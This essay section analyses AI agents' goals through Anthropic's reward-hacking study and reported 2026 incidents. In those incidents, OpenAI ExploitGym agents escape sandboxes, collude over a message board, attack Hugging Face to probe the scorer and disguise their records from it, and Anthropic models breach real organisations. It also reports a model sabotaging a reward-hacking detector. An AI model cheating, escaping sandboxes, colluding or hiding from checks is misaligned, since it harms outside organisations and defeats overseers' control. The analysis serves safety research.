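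In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's own production training where they knew cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also became worse on tests unrelated to the cheating. For example, when asked to help with code for a tool that would detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts.

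The sabotage is a more plausible example of a goal that extends beyond the immediate task than anything in CoinRun. A detector wouldn't lower the model's score on its current task, so weakening the detector makes most sense if the model's goal includes cheating in future. But a model might also do this if training had given it the general character of a cheat, without any plan for the future. The researchers had also made ways to cheat easier for the model to discover than they would normally be, so the experiment can't show how often this happens by accident.

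The most useful result on how far trained goals reach came from changing the model's instructions. In some training runs, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable, for instance because it would help them understand the environment. Anthropic calls this technique inoculation prompting. The model still cheated at almost every opportunity, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75–90%.

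The usual explanation is that human writing links cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so rewarding a model for cheating against its developers' wishes strengthens a general tendency to act against people's wishes. If the developers have permitted the cheating, rewarding it shouldn't have this effect. A poker player who bluffs all evening hasn't been practising dishonesty towards friends, because everyone at the table has agreed to bluffing. The computer security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment probably worked the same way.

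Two models can do similar things in the same sandbox, for the same reward, and behave very differently outside it because the sandbox was described to them differently. This makes sense if a model uses concepts from pretraining to learn what its behaviour means, then acts on that meaning in new settings. A theorem prover trained from scratch couldn't do this. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a goal generalises directly from whatever behaviour earned reward. The experiment concerns which kinds of behaviour carry over, but it didn't measure how far into the future the model's goals extended or how much of the world they covered.

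### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left their sandboxes and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had designed this as an experiment, but the agents left long written records of their reasoning.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the agents were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to take part in the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.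 OpenAI published its own technical report the same month.

There are three ways to read what the agents were after.

1. They had a goal about the outside world, such as lasting control over other people's computers.
2. They had a local goal, such as a good score, and used the outside world as a means to it.
3. They took Hugging Face to be part of the exercise, since the exercise was about breaking into software.

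Early coverage was sympathetic to the third reading. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The later records mostly contradict this reading. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. In a sample of 10 to 30 records, METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the exercise. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another explained why it carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

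The second reading has the most support. METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
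| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. This disagreement matters less than it may seem for the question of how far trained goals reach, because an agent could pursue either aim for the sake of its score.

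Agents that only wanted a score might have stopped much sooner. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary under the same title that within four hours the agents had a general way of producing the right answer to any of the tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios, for *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that they kept working together even after that. She compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

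The agents had a reason to continue. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and mistakenly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't switched on that check, so the agents could have handed in the answers and passed. Given what they believed, finding out about the scorer was a sensible way to get a better score.

Many of the agents also had nothing to lose by leaving the sandbox. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task has even more reason to act outside its environment than the coin collector that messages the electrician, because it expects no reward if it follows the rules. Even a small chance of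 success outside is therefore worth a lot of effort.

### Agents that helped each other

Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a goal about their own score. They shared discoveries that could help only others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would benefit the group. A few arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after their own runs had finished. One reasoned that it would never see the result but that sending the information would be altruistic.

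If we treat a single run as the episode, this agent acted on a goal that extended beyond it. This is the clearest sign in the published records of a goal with a wider scope. The goal concerned other agents' results on the same set of tests over the next few days, which is much broader than one agent's score but much narrower than the future of the world.

The sacrifices were also often smaller than they sound. Agents that had already seen an answer obtained by cheating thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they believed they had little to lose. Others had nearly used up their computing budgets. Agents with more to lose sometimes hesitated or withdrew. One planned an experiment on the scorer but dropped it shortly before submitting its answer. It had estimated a chance of under 5% that the experiment would be useful, while the chance of spoiling its own result might be over 20%.

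OpenAI has a plausible explanation for the cooperation. It trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to improvised ways of communicating, so the message board triggered it too. Some agents may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions.

The evidence is mixed for the first reading, that the agents wanted something from the outside world itself. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in infrastructure or login details, which are useful for almost any goal. But an agent that wanted lasting power over outside computers would have good reason to hide from the people who could take it away, and METR found that the agents only rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by humans, though they put great effort into disguising their records from the automated scorer. A search of all the records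 found no agents that alerted anyone either, and only between three and six that considered it.

These findings have serious limits. The records were far too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. That model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR didn't have time to check carefully how it had classified their motives. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influences its behaviour.

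The records also don't show what an agent does once its score is safe, which would best separate the first two readings. An agent whose only goal was the score should then lose interest in Hugging Face, while one with a goal about the outside world should carry on. The agents never believed they had solved the problem of the scorer, and many of their runs ended abruptly early on 12 July. Researchers could test this by giving an agent in a simulated network full marks, telling it so, and leaving it running.

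### What the training had rewarded

The sandbox hadn't been fully closed during training either, so the attack is a less clear example than it first seems of a goal learned inside a sandbox extending beyond it.

OpenAI reviewed its training runs after the incident. In one task, an agent had to post a message on a social media site so that the site displayed a particular time, but its tools couldn't set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that it had far more access than anyone intended, changed the time directly, and received a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program, and got its reward by finding the original and copying it. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the main model, and that in at least one run, the agent also probed off-limits parts of the system more often.

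Some agents in training had also reached the internet and left messages for one another as early as May. The main model in the July attack had trained while this was possible. So leaving the sandbox was a less novel means for these agents than it first appears. Training had also sometimes rewarded them for going past the limits of a task when the intended route was blocked.

The incident is weaker evidence for Ngo's prediction because training had directly selected for some of the behaviour that caused the trouble. It is also a problem for anyone relying on a sandbox to keep goals local. The argument that outside events can't affect the reward holds only while the sandbox is sealed, and a capable system on a difficult task has a reason to look for gaps. If it finds one and earns reward by using it, training begins to favour attention to the outside world.

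An agent's setting also made a large difference. OpenAI later built a test of how often its models try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for its public products. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds. As with Anthropic's permission to cheat, a description of the situation greatly changed what the model did, though here it came after training. We don't know whether the instructions changed the agents' goals or only the means they considered.

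### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

At the end of July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations. According to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026), the incidents happened during misconfigured evaluations going back to April and involved three models, one of which was for internal use.

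The third reading is more plausible here than in the OpenAI case. Suppose developers tell a model to break into the computers it finds on a practice network, but a setup error connects that network to the internet. The model may then attack a real company, mistaking it for one of the practice targets. Its goal could be entirely local, and its mistake would be like that of the gull chicks that pecked at a painted rod.

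The test was misconfigured, but the model may still have noticed that the organisation was real and continued for the sake of its score, which is the second reading. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had also described incidents in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Those incidents fit the second reading better. METR has asked companies to investigate the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training produced them.

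The second and third readings could both be true of one incident. A model might first mistake a real company for a practice target, then find signs that it was real and carry on. To distinguish this from honest confusion, investigators would need to know when the model first had good evidence that it had left the exercise, and what it did next. The public reports of a breach don't settle that. Clearer boundaries would help prevent another breach if the model had misunderstood its task, but not if it had understood the boundary and crossed it for a better score.
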